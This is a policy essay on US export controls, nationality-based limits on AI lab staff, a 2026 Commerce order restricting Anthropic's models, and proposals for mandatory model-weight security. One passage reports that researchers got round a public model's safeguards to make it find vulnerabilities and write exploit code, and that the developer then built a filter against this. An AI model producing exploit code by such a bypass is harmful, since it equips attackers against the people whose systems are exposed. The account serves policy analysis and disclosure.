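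Each licence application covers one person. The employer submits the employee's passport, visa, work permit and résumé, and must explain any gap in education or employment. The application also describes the technology, the work and any military service. BIS's stated policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts its conditions. The employer then reports every year on the employee's job and immigration status, until the employee leaves or gets a green card.

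Applications normally include the firm's technology control plan, which BIS checks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. A good plan reduces the number of licences a firm needs by separating the few projects that require them from the rest. Until BIS decides, the employer must keep the person the licence would cover away from the controlled work, which can be a serious delay in a field where a model is out of date within a year.

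AI developers can find it hard to tell what counts as controlled technology. A rule issued in January 2025 would have covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Most work on a commercial model has therefore needed no licence. But a model's answers can themselves contain controlled technology, as Khawam and Schnabel explain in Just Security. For example, an employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help build a chemical weapon might receive information that the law restricts.

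### Chinese nationals and the arms-export rules

The restrictions are tightest under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on military technology. An employer who applies for a licence for a Chinese engineer has some chance of getting one under the Commerce Department's rules, but the State Department's policy under ITAR is to refuse.

The two sets of rules also define a person's country differently. BIS uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. ITAR counts every citizenship a person holds or has ever held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

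| Employee in the United States | Commerce rules treat a release as an export to | ITAR treats a release as an export to |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | China | China |
| Canadian citizen on a work visa who used to be a Chinese citizen | Canada | Canada and China |
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | Nowhere | Nowhere |
| US citizen born in China | Nowhere | Nowhere |

The second row is close to an example BIS has used. A researcher who left China as a child and holds only a Canadian passport can count as Canadian under one set of rules and Chinese under the other.

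A developer cannot always know in advance whether a model's answer will fall under the Commerce rules or ITAR. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that labs may have to keep Chinese nationals out of work designed to draw weapons information from a model, such as some chemical and nuclear tests, but not away from models in general. This would still exclude people by nationality, but only from a handful of jobs.

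Under one part of ITAR, access can depend on a person's contacts and not just their nationality. Section 126.18 lets a foreign company that has lawfully received American military technology share it with employees from other countries. The company may rely on a security clearance from its own government or apply the substantive-contacts test that Khawam and Schnabel want AI developers to adopt. Under eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, an employee with substantive contacts in China counts as a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise.

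The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011), the notice that introduced the test, says that having relatives in a restricted country would not disqualify anyone if the relationship posed no risk of diversion, and neither would a trip there. Contact with that country's officials, even relatives, would call for closer scrutiny.

The exemption applies only to foreign organisations and international bodies, so an American developer cannot use it for its own staff in California. As a result, a British defence firm may be able to clear a Chinese engineer to see American technical data that an American firm could not show the same person. For American labs the exemption is therefore only a model, and Congress or the State Department would have to act before they could use it.

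### The order of June 2026

*The Information* reported that before June the administration had considered a much wider restriction, which would have barred foreign employees of American labs from the most advanced models. According to Just Security's account of that report, objections from industry kept the idea out of the executive order of 2 June.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer networks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

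Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence to export the models to any country or give any foreign person access to them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The stated reason was a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance.

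Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the concern. The company believed the concern was the bypass, which it considered narrow and minor. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. Its foreign employees also lost access. NDTV, citing *The New York Times*, reported that many staff still did not know why nearly a week later.

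It is unclear which employees the order covered. Anthropic described it as applying to "any foreign national", which would include green-card holders. Lawyers who have written about the letter use the term "foreign person", which under export law excludes them.

The order's legal basis was new. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, written by lawyers at Mayer Brown, notes that a bill then before Congress would have given Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought Commerce did not already have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

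The department did have an established power to "inform" a company privately that it needs a licence, and had regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence finding and whether other models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

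Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that a letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The letter also exempted the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, whose own foreign staff had been without Mythos for two weeks. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reported that on 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, expressly including deemed exports. Customers regained access to Fable the next day.

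According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. It also promised officials earlier access to future models and faster warnings about bypasses. None of these measures had anything to do with nationality. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

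A nationality rule was poorly suited to the problem. If a bypass makes a public model dangerous, an American criminal can use it as easily as a Russian officer can, and the officer will not give his real nationality when he opens an account. The rule made even less sense for Anthropic's staff, who were not the source of the complaint. Critics have also called the order arbitrary, but a consistent version would have had the same flaws.

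The episode worried other developers because the order's reasoning was not specific to Anthropic. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote that if the order was real policy and not political retribution, other labs would face the same restrictions. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a report in *The Information*.

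### The argument for excluding foreign staff

A better argument for exclusion concerns insiders, and it has three premises:

1. Some states can coerce their citizens abroad into spying.

2. Nationality therefore predicts which employees are a risk.

3. Excluding those employees removes more risk than it costs.

The argument supports barring citizens of particular states, but not the order Lutnick gave in June, which treated a Canadian and a Chinese citizen alike. Supporters of a general bar would have to show that allied governments pose a comparable danger, or that distinguishing between countries is too difficult. The second claim is weak, since the deemed-export rule has distinguished between employees by country for decades.

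### Can states coerce their citizens abroad?

Foreign governments can put pressure on their citizens abroad, and some do. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Beijing can also pressure people who live beyond the reach of its courts. In 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a campaign to force a former Chinese official living in New Jersey to return to China. One of them had helped leave a note at the man's house promising that his wife and children would be all right if he returned and spent ten years in prison.

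That campaign targeted a fugitive, and most publicly known coercion by China targets fugitives, dissidents and members of persecuted minorities. It is hard to find public cases of a state forcing an engineer to steal technology. Linwei Ding, the engineer who stole Google's files, was trying to build a company. There may be more coercion than is publicly known, because victims who give in have good reason to keep quiet.

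The larger problem with restricting access by nationality is that foreign governments get their leverage mainly from family and property, which people keep when they change passports. A naturalised American whose parents live in Shanghai is more exposed to Chinese pressure than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to Vancouver. The risk of such pressure is real, but it is at least as good a reason to ask about relatives as about citizenship.

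### Does nationality predict risk?

Birthplace predicts espionage to some extent. In 2021 Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a count of people identified as spies in the United States between 1990 and 2019. The annual chance that a foreign-born resident would be caught in espionage or a related crime was about 1 in 2.2 million, roughly six times the chance for someone born in America (about 1 in 13.1 million). Cato favours immigration, so it had no motive to exaggerate the difference.

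The count includes only people whom the authorities identified, and investigators may look harder at immigrants. It also covers the whole population, whereas foreign services concentrate on people with access to something valuable. Even so, a sixfold difference is too large to dismiss. Its practical value is doubtful, because the higher risk is still tiny and almost everyone excluded by a nationality rule would be innocent.

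A bar based on export law would also miss many of the people it was meant to stop, because export law does not cover citizens or permanent residents. Ding got his green card the year before he began copying Google's files, and Alfozan, the engineer accused of recording meetings at OpenAI, also had one. When the State Department proposed its contacts test, one commenter wanted to keep a stricter rule based on nationality or place of birth and cited the prosecutions of Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia. The department answered that its proposal would not have affected those prosecutions, because all three men were naturalised Americans, and that all three would have failed the contacts test.

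Foreign intelligence services also try to recruit US citizens, whom a nationality bar would not exclude. In 2022 a jury convicted Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, of acting as an agent for Beijing. He had bought background reports for his handlers on eight possible recruits. All eight were born in China or Taiwan and, according to the criminal complaint, had become US citizens. Ji himself held a visa, so a nationality bar would have kept him out of a sensitive job, but his handlers were more interested in people who already had such jobs.

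Immigration status also depends partly on the wait for a green card. US law caps the share of employment-based green cards that can go to people born in any one country, so engineers born in India or China often wait years longer than those born in Germany. A researcher who has worked in California for 12 years may still be a foreign person only because too many others born in the same country applied first.

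Extending the bar to permanent residents and naturalised citizens would keep out more spies, but it would require new law, run into constitutional protections for citizens, and exclude many of the people who built the American industry.

### How much American AI depends on foreigners

The usual figure, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, is that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. This is a very loose upper limit on the share of these researchers that a bar on foreign persons would exclude, because it includes Americans who studied abroad, naturalised citizens and green-card holders, whom the bar would not affect.

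No public source gives the share of each developer's technical staff who are foreign persons under export law, which is the number that matters most. Ball's estimate that foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at leading labs comes closer, but it too may include permanent residents, who are not foreign persons under that law.

MacroPolo, a think tank that belonged to the Paulson Institute, tracked researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. In its 2022 edition, 38 percent of the top researchers at American institutions had first degrees from China and 37 percent had first degrees from the United States. Just Security attributes different figures to MacroPolo: 38 percent of researchers at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier, and 72 percent of China-educated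 AI researchers now work in the United States.

The 72 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the 2022 edition, in which people with first degrees from China made up 47 percent of top researchers worldwide and institutions in China employed 28 percent. If nearly all of that 28 percent had studied in China, well over half of the China-educated researchers were already working there. The 72 percent figure may describe a narrower group. Either way, American labs employ many people who began their studies in China.

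More recent evidence suggests that Chinese researchers who come to the United States tend to stay. In late 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 were still at American universities or companies. This is a small group of people who had already settled, so it doesn't show whether new graduates still want to come.

China also depends less on returning researchers than it once did. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that, of about 200 researchers who wrote papers for the Chinese developer DeepSeek, more than half had never left China to study or work. A nationality bar would probably send some talent to China, as critics often warn, but DeepSeek built strong models mostly without returning researchers. The more certain effect is that American developers would lose people they have already hired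 and trained.

A bar on all foreigners would harm diplomatic relations as well. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the June order encouraged allies to build their own models by showing that they could lose access to American ones overnight. An American developer with an office in London would also have to decide whether its British staff could work on its best model.

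### The China Initiative

The China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022, is the closest thing to a test of a nationality-focused crackdown. It aimed to prosecute economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. Because it targeted individuals and did not bar anyone from a job, it only partly shows what excluding people by nationality would do.

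In December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* assembled the fullest public record from court files and the department's announcements. It found 77 cases against 148 people, 88 percent of them of Chinese heritage. Forty of the 148 had pleaded guilty or been convicted. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both spying for a state and ordinary theft of trade secrets.

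The 27 percent conviction rate cannot fairly be compared with the much higher usual federal rate, because some cases were still open and many defendants were in China, where no American court could try them. The journalists also had to decide which cases counted, because the department never published a definition. The initiative's successes included the conviction of Yanjun Xu, the Chinese intelligence officer who pursued jet-engine secrets.

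Its record with academics was much worse. Many of these cases alleged only that a researcher had hidden Chinese funding or a second job. Prosecutors dropped the case against Gang Chen at MIT, a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and an appeals court threw out the last remaining conviction of Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, in 2024. By the time the department ended the initiative, its national security chief, Matthew Olsen, had found no evidence that prosecutors acted out of bias, but he thought the initiative had created a harmful perception of bias.

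The best-known study of its effects on scientists is a 2023 paper by Yu Xie and colleagues in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. It is based on a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had won federal grants, 45 percent now avoided applying for them.

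These numbers probably overstate the fear among Chinese-American scientists as a whole. An advocacy group, the Asian American Scholar Forum, ran the survey, and worried people are more likely to answer one. The survey went out while the prosecutions were in the news, and it had no comparison group of other scientists. Scientists who think about leaving also may not leave.

The researchers therefore also tracked departures, using the addresses scientists give on their papers. Almost 20,000 scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States left between 2010 and 2021. Departures rose by 75 percent after the initiative began, and about two-thirds of those leaving went to China. But departures had been rising before 2018, Chinese universities were offering more money, and the pandemic disrupted travel and visas in 2020 and 2021. The data are consistent with the initiative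 driving scientists away, but they do not show how many left because of it.

Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) used a stronger design, comparing the careers of ethnically Chinese students with those of other students before and after relations with China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, Chinese students became 16 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did enter became 4 percent less likely to stay in the country after graduating. Much of this period came before the initiative, so the study measures the effect of the general political climate. The students also became more likely to go to other English-speaking countries, so those countries gained students as well as China.

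The two results fit the Carnegie finding quite well. Hostility seems to deter prospective students more than it drives out established researchers. If so, the main harm from a nationality bar would appear only some years later, when there would be fewer people to hire.

### When one theft outweighs many hires

Supporters of exclusion make the serious objection that talent statistics only count people and so don't measure the danger, which lies in a few very large losses. A single employee who copied the weights of a leading model could harm the country more than hundreds of honest researchers help it.

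Some simple arithmetic shows when the reply works. Suppose an employee has an annual probability *p* of committing a theft that does damage *L*. Excluding that employee removes a share *r* of the danger, because a foreign service may simply recruit someone else. Losing the employee costs *c* a year. Exclusion is worthwhile if:

p × L × r > c

The number of employees does not matter, because it multiplies both sides equally. If, to use invented figures, the damage is $10 billion, *r* is one half and losing a good researcher costs $5 million, *p* has to exceed 1 in 1,000 a year. That is 2,200 times the rate at which the authorities caught foreign-born residents spying in Nowrasteh's count. Staff at AI developers are far more attractive targets than the average resident, and many spies go uncaught, but that is a large gap for these two factors to explain.

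If a stolen model gives a rival a decisive military or economic advantage and so causes $1 trillion in damage, *p* needs to exceed only 1 in 100,000. That threshold is 22 times the rate in the count, but a rate that high is quite plausible for people with access to the weights. The security reply is therefore strongest for the models that developers expect to build next.

But at such stakes the formula would also justify excluding some American-born employees, and no developer can exclude everybody. An American-born employee would pass the same threshold at about 131 times the native-born rate, which is also plausible for someone whom several foreign services are trying to recruit. The formula also compares exclusion with doing nothing, when the real alternative is to reduce what any one employee can take. If two-person approval and output limits already stop 80 percent of thefts by insiders,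 exclusion can prevent only some of the remaining 20 percent. In the $10 billion example, *p* would then have to exceed 1 in 200 to justify exclusion.

Exclusion can also create the danger it is meant to prevent. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the US government took away his security clearance on suspicion of communism, and in 1955 it let him go to China, where he led the country's missile programme. If an AI developer dismissed a researcher, that researcher would take much of the company's know-how with them and have a reason to use it elsewhere.

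The case for a nationality rule is strongest where an employee could copy raw weights or extract weapons designs from an unreleased model, and the employee's government is hostile and known to pressure its citizens. There are few such jobs, the possible loss is enormous, and ITAR already limits foreign nationals' access to weapons information. A developer would still have to examine the family ties and foreign contacts of American citizens in these jobs, which a nationality rule would not address. For other staff, graded vetting covers the same risk and also reaches the citizens and green-card holders whom a nationality rule would miss.

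## Should AI developers be legally required to meet security standards?

Output limits, graded vetting and other protections can prevent theft only if developers choose to pay for them. In the United States, that choice is still almost entirely up to the companies. The federal government has offered them help and obtained promises from them, and some lawmakers now want to make security measures mandatory.

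### Help for companies that want it

The offer of help is in section 4(c) of NSPM-11, the memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. The White House gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The agencies must form the partnerships but can choose what they include. They may share threat intelligence, join in mock attacks, help with vetting, help to secure data centres and take on security research that companies could not do alone. They may also give developers the kind of technical support that defence contractors already get.

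The 120 days ran out on 3 October. No agency appears to have announced a partnership by then or in the two months since. This is weak evidence of failure, because some of the work may be classified and no company wants to advertise the security gaps that the NSA is helping it close. But outsiders can't judge whether voluntary help is working, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on it.

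The day after the deadline, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and critical infrastructure. CISA, the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency, had no visible part in it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

The NSA has also become more involved through the government's voluntary testing of new models, in which it has a key role. It wants broader access, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. In December VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, "like a secret regulatory regime". The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. But VandeHei also wrote that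 the labs still handle their own security. Officials may therefore hold back a dangerous model without anyone checking how easily a thief could copy it.

### The September accord and Khanna's letters

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on what models can do, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

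None of the four layers mentions protecting model weights from theft. The accord refers to cybersecurity, but in a list of dangerous capabilities a model might have. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That promise is about containing a model, so a company could keep it and still leave the weights poorly protected, for example on an engineer's laptop.

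The accord also has no means of enforcement. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". If Congress codified only these steps, the law would also fail to cover theft.

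Ro Khanna asked the five developers about theft the next day, in letters that Alper reported. He argued that no country's security and economic prospects had ever depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies, and that theft of an advanced model by a hostile group could endanger humanity. The companies did not immediately comment, and none appears to have published a reply by early December.

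An earlier exchange suggests that the replies may be incomplete. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. Both companies sent some information, but neither gave everything the members asked for, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

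A letter from a member of the minority party has no legal force, so the companies can choose how much of it to answer. That may change in January, when Democrats take control of the House and their committee chairs can issue subpoenas. Trump has already made such inquiries harder. On 20 November he ordered federal contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) summarizes the order. A developer with a Pentagon contract could still describe its own encryption to Khanna, but it might have to withhold what the NSA had told it.

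### Duties in Europe, California and New York

The European Union, California and New York have gone beyond promises and set legal requirements. Only the EU requires developers to protect their models to a certain level of security, while California and New York mainly require them to publish their security practices.

| | European Union, AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
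| Duty on weight security | "Adequate" protection for the model and the buildings and machines that hold it | Publish security practices for unreleased weights, and follow them | Much the same as California |
| Who sets the level | The developer at first, subject to the European Commission's judgement | The developer | The developer |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
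| In force | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires adequate security for general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Because "adequate" is vague, the Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. A developer that signs the code must state which attackers its defences are meant to stop, including at least non-state outsiders and the company's own insiders. It then adopts the measures in the code's appendix, such as encrypting stored weights and commissioning outside security reviews, or alternatives that achieve the same result.

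An earlier draft of the code set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final version dropped that requirement and tied the security goal to a model's present and expected abilities, so a developer must decide whether Chinese state hackers are among the attackers it expects. The code exempts models less capable than one anyone can already download. Companies can decline to sign, as Meta did, but must then satisfy Article 55 in some other way.

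California's law requires large developers to publish their security practices and follow them, and the state's attorney general can seek a fine if they don't. But a company can lower its legal risk by promising less. A developer that promises two-person approval for every export of weights could break the law through one careless mistake, but it would be hard to break a promise of "appropriate access controls." Stelling and colleagues had already found that many of the industry's promises were too vague to check.

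A developer with annual sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million under European law, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. A lawsuit would also embarrass the company, but avoiding a $1 million fine would not justify a $300 million security programme.

### Proposals in Washington

Feldman and colleagues addressed their eight measures, published on 30 November, to the president rather than Congress. A president can act faster, but a later president can revoke an executive order. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models tell the government how they protected the models' weights. Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

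The president can most easily impose security standards through federal contracts. NSPM-11 required defence and intelligence officials to draw up "baseline AI security practices" for their own agencies within the same 120 days, and lawyers at Crowell & Moring expect the memorandum's general principles to become contract requirements. The AI security framework that Congress ordered in the last defence act would also apply through contracts. A developer could avoid both sets of requirements by giving up government work.

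The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, suggested giving companies privileged access to the electricity grid only if they could prove that their security would prevent foreign theft. This condition would be harder to escape because every leading developer, including those that sell nothing to the Pentagon, needs huge amounts of power. However, it would work best on new data centres, and a company could keep training its models in old ones.

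The bills in Congress range from a research project to daily fines. The mildest is the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the NSA write a security "playbook" for developers. SC Media reports that senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young sponsor a version covering theft of model weights and insider threats. The NSA would have 270 days to identify which parts of an AI company would do the most harm if stolen, and to publish unclassified advice alongside a classified version. According to congress.wiki (2025), the bill creates no new rules or enforcement powers. It would still fill a gap, since RAND's report is two years old and RAND never meant it as a standard.

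Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would do much more. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to register their most capable models and give the weights to the NSA at least 21 days before release. A company that refused would pay at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available. The bill's text (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers any model that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security or public health. That could include many models.

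I doubt this bill would make theft less likely. Its central duty helps the NSA find out what a model can do, but it also puts another copy of every leading model on government computers, although RAND's first advice was to keep copies few. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published some of the NSA's hacking tools, even though the agency guards its secrets better than most. Criminals and foreign states then used the tools to cripple hospitals and shipping firms. NSA staff could instead test a model on the developer's own servers. The minimum fine is also small. It comes to $36.5 million over a full year, less than one day's sales for the $20 billion company above. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors.

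Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have focused on transparency. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess their models' risks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that government-licensed private auditors would have checked compliance. In July the pair produced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which defines acceptable protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a test that inspectors would find very hard to apply to a server room.

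*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The changes it describes would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors, but they do not include a minimum level of protection for model weights. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress had sections on cybersecurity standards for these developers and on penalties, but it never became law.

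All the current bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a binding standard, overriding him would take 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes, so supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has pushed back on calls for new AI safety rules, so a contract condition or a clause in a defence bill is more likely than a separate law.

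### Who gets hurt when a model is stolen

Supporters of legal requirements argue that a theft from an AI developer would harm people who have no connection with it. Because much of the harm falls on others, the developer spends too little on preventing it, and one that spends more falls behind its rivals. Supporters say only the government can make all developers take the same care, and they believe it could write a sensible rule and check that developers follow it.

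Recent work on encryption is the best example of the first step. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials this year that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind codes that protect the internet. They had not broken those codes but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. Such a theft would harm banks, hospitals and anyone who sends private messages, while the developers would lose almost no customers.

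The administration asked the companies to pause this research, and it is unclear whether all of them did. As far as anyone knows, it took no other action. The example also shows a limit of the usual proposals, since a law that protected only model weights would not cover a mathematical method that fits in a short document.

The theft of most models would usually do little harm, because a rival may soon publish a similar one or copy its abilities by distillation. This objection to the first step is a reason to limit a legal duty to the few models whose abilities nobody else can yet download, as the European code does.

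### Would developers spend enough without a law?

Companies have strong reasons to prevent theft of their models, which are their main product. A developer would lose sales and investors if a rival obtained its best model. Critics of regulation can fairly question whether officials would care more about protecting a company's property than the company does.

The answer depends on how the losses divide. A developer acting in its own interest will pay for a security measure if

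reduction in the chance of theft × the developer's own loss > cost of the measure

whereas for the public the measure is worth buying if

reduction in the chance of theft × (the developer's loss + everyone else's loss) > cost of the measure

Suppose a security measure costs $300 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft from 5 percent to 3 percent. If a theft would cost the developer $5 billion, the measure saves the developer an average of $100 million a year, so the developer will not buy it. If the theft would also cost other people $45 billion, the total saving averages $1 billion a year, more than three times what the measure costs.

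These figures are hypothetical, and different figures would support the critics. A developer that stood to lose more than $15 billion would buy the measure without being required to. The leading developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so a loss of that size is plausible.

A developer's loss from the theft of its model depends heavily on who steals it. A competitor that sold a cheap copy would take the developer's customers, but a spy agency that quietly used the model to break into power stations would take none, and the developer might never find out. Companies therefore have the least reason to defend against the thieves who could do the most public harm. I think this is the strongest argument for legal requirements, but it applies mainly to the expensive defences needed against states, because ordinary precautions against criminals and rivals mostly save companies at least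 as much as they cost.

Congress could try to correct the imbalance by making developers liable for the harm thieves do with stolen models. Lau and colleagues mention that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants liability rules for AI in general. A developer that expected to pay the $45 billion in losses that would otherwise fall on other people would buy the measure. Courts would struggle to apply such a rule, though, because a victim would have to prove that an unknown attacker had used a particular stolen model. The largest losses could also exceed what the developer could pay.

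### The cost of going first

Security takes time as well as money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay of 30 November that the company would delay training its next model to improve its safeguards. He wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that he also wants the government to have the authority to halt development of a model that has become too powerful to contain easily.

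Amodei's own decision is a good objection to his argument, because Anthropic accepted the delay without a law and OpenAI had recently made similar decisions. Competition evidently does not force these companies to ignore every danger. But each found it easier to slow down when the other was doing the same, and no agreement guarantees that this will continue. A company with weaker finances or less public attention might behave differently. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column.

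An American law would not slow Chinese developers, which critics regard as the decisive problem. Safety rules that delay testing or release do reduce the United States' lead. Security rules can also delay work, but they preserve some of that lead by preventing theft, so their net effect depends on how much work they interrupt. Requiring two people to approve any export of model weights would interrupt very little, while moving all research to isolated networks would interrupt a great deal.

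### Can the government write a useful rule?

Technical rules go out of date. The 110 practices in CMMC come from a 2020 edition of a federal standard that the government's standards institute replaced in 2024. AI changes much faster than office networks. A law written in 2024 around the security chips then on sale would have required equipment that developers now consider inadequate.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this by naming in the law the attackers that a developer must be able to stop, and leaving the methods to agency guidance that is updated each year. The drawback is that compliance is harder to check than it would be under a rule requiring specific equipment. An inspector can see whether a door has two locks, but nobody can certify that a network would defeat China's best hackers. Even if a team fails to break in during a three-week test, attackers with more time might succeed.

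Washington may not have the staff to enforce security standards. Brackett (2026) wrote in *Supply chain*, for the Atlantic Council think tank, that the government's capacity had shrunk. The administration dissolved the board that investigated major hacks, and CISA and the national database of software flaws have had backlogs and funding problems. VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models by attacking them.

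The task is more manageable because there are few AI developers. CMMC has to cover tens of thousands of contractors, whereas inspecting a dozen AI developers twice a year would require 24 inspections. The difficulty would be hiring a few dozen exceptional people, because the developers would want to hire them too.

The administration's secrecy about its own rules is less encouraging. The June executive order led to a framework for the most advanced models, but officials shared it with only some companies and did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about this. The framework was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who could read it. Some details of a security standard should stay secret because they would help attackers, but the government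 should publish which companies the standard applies to and what happens if they fail to meet it. Leicht expects tighter state control in any case and wants security measures that spread power. Publishing the criteria would be a modest start.

### Small developers, researchers and whistleblowers

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that the biggest companies would write rules to suit themselves. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, but small firms that adapt models for particular businesses could not. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a post on a commentary blog, makes a similar complaint about the September accord. The six signatories already have the safety teams and board committees the accord describes, so a law based on it would cost them almost nothing, while smaller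 rivals would have to set these up from scratch.

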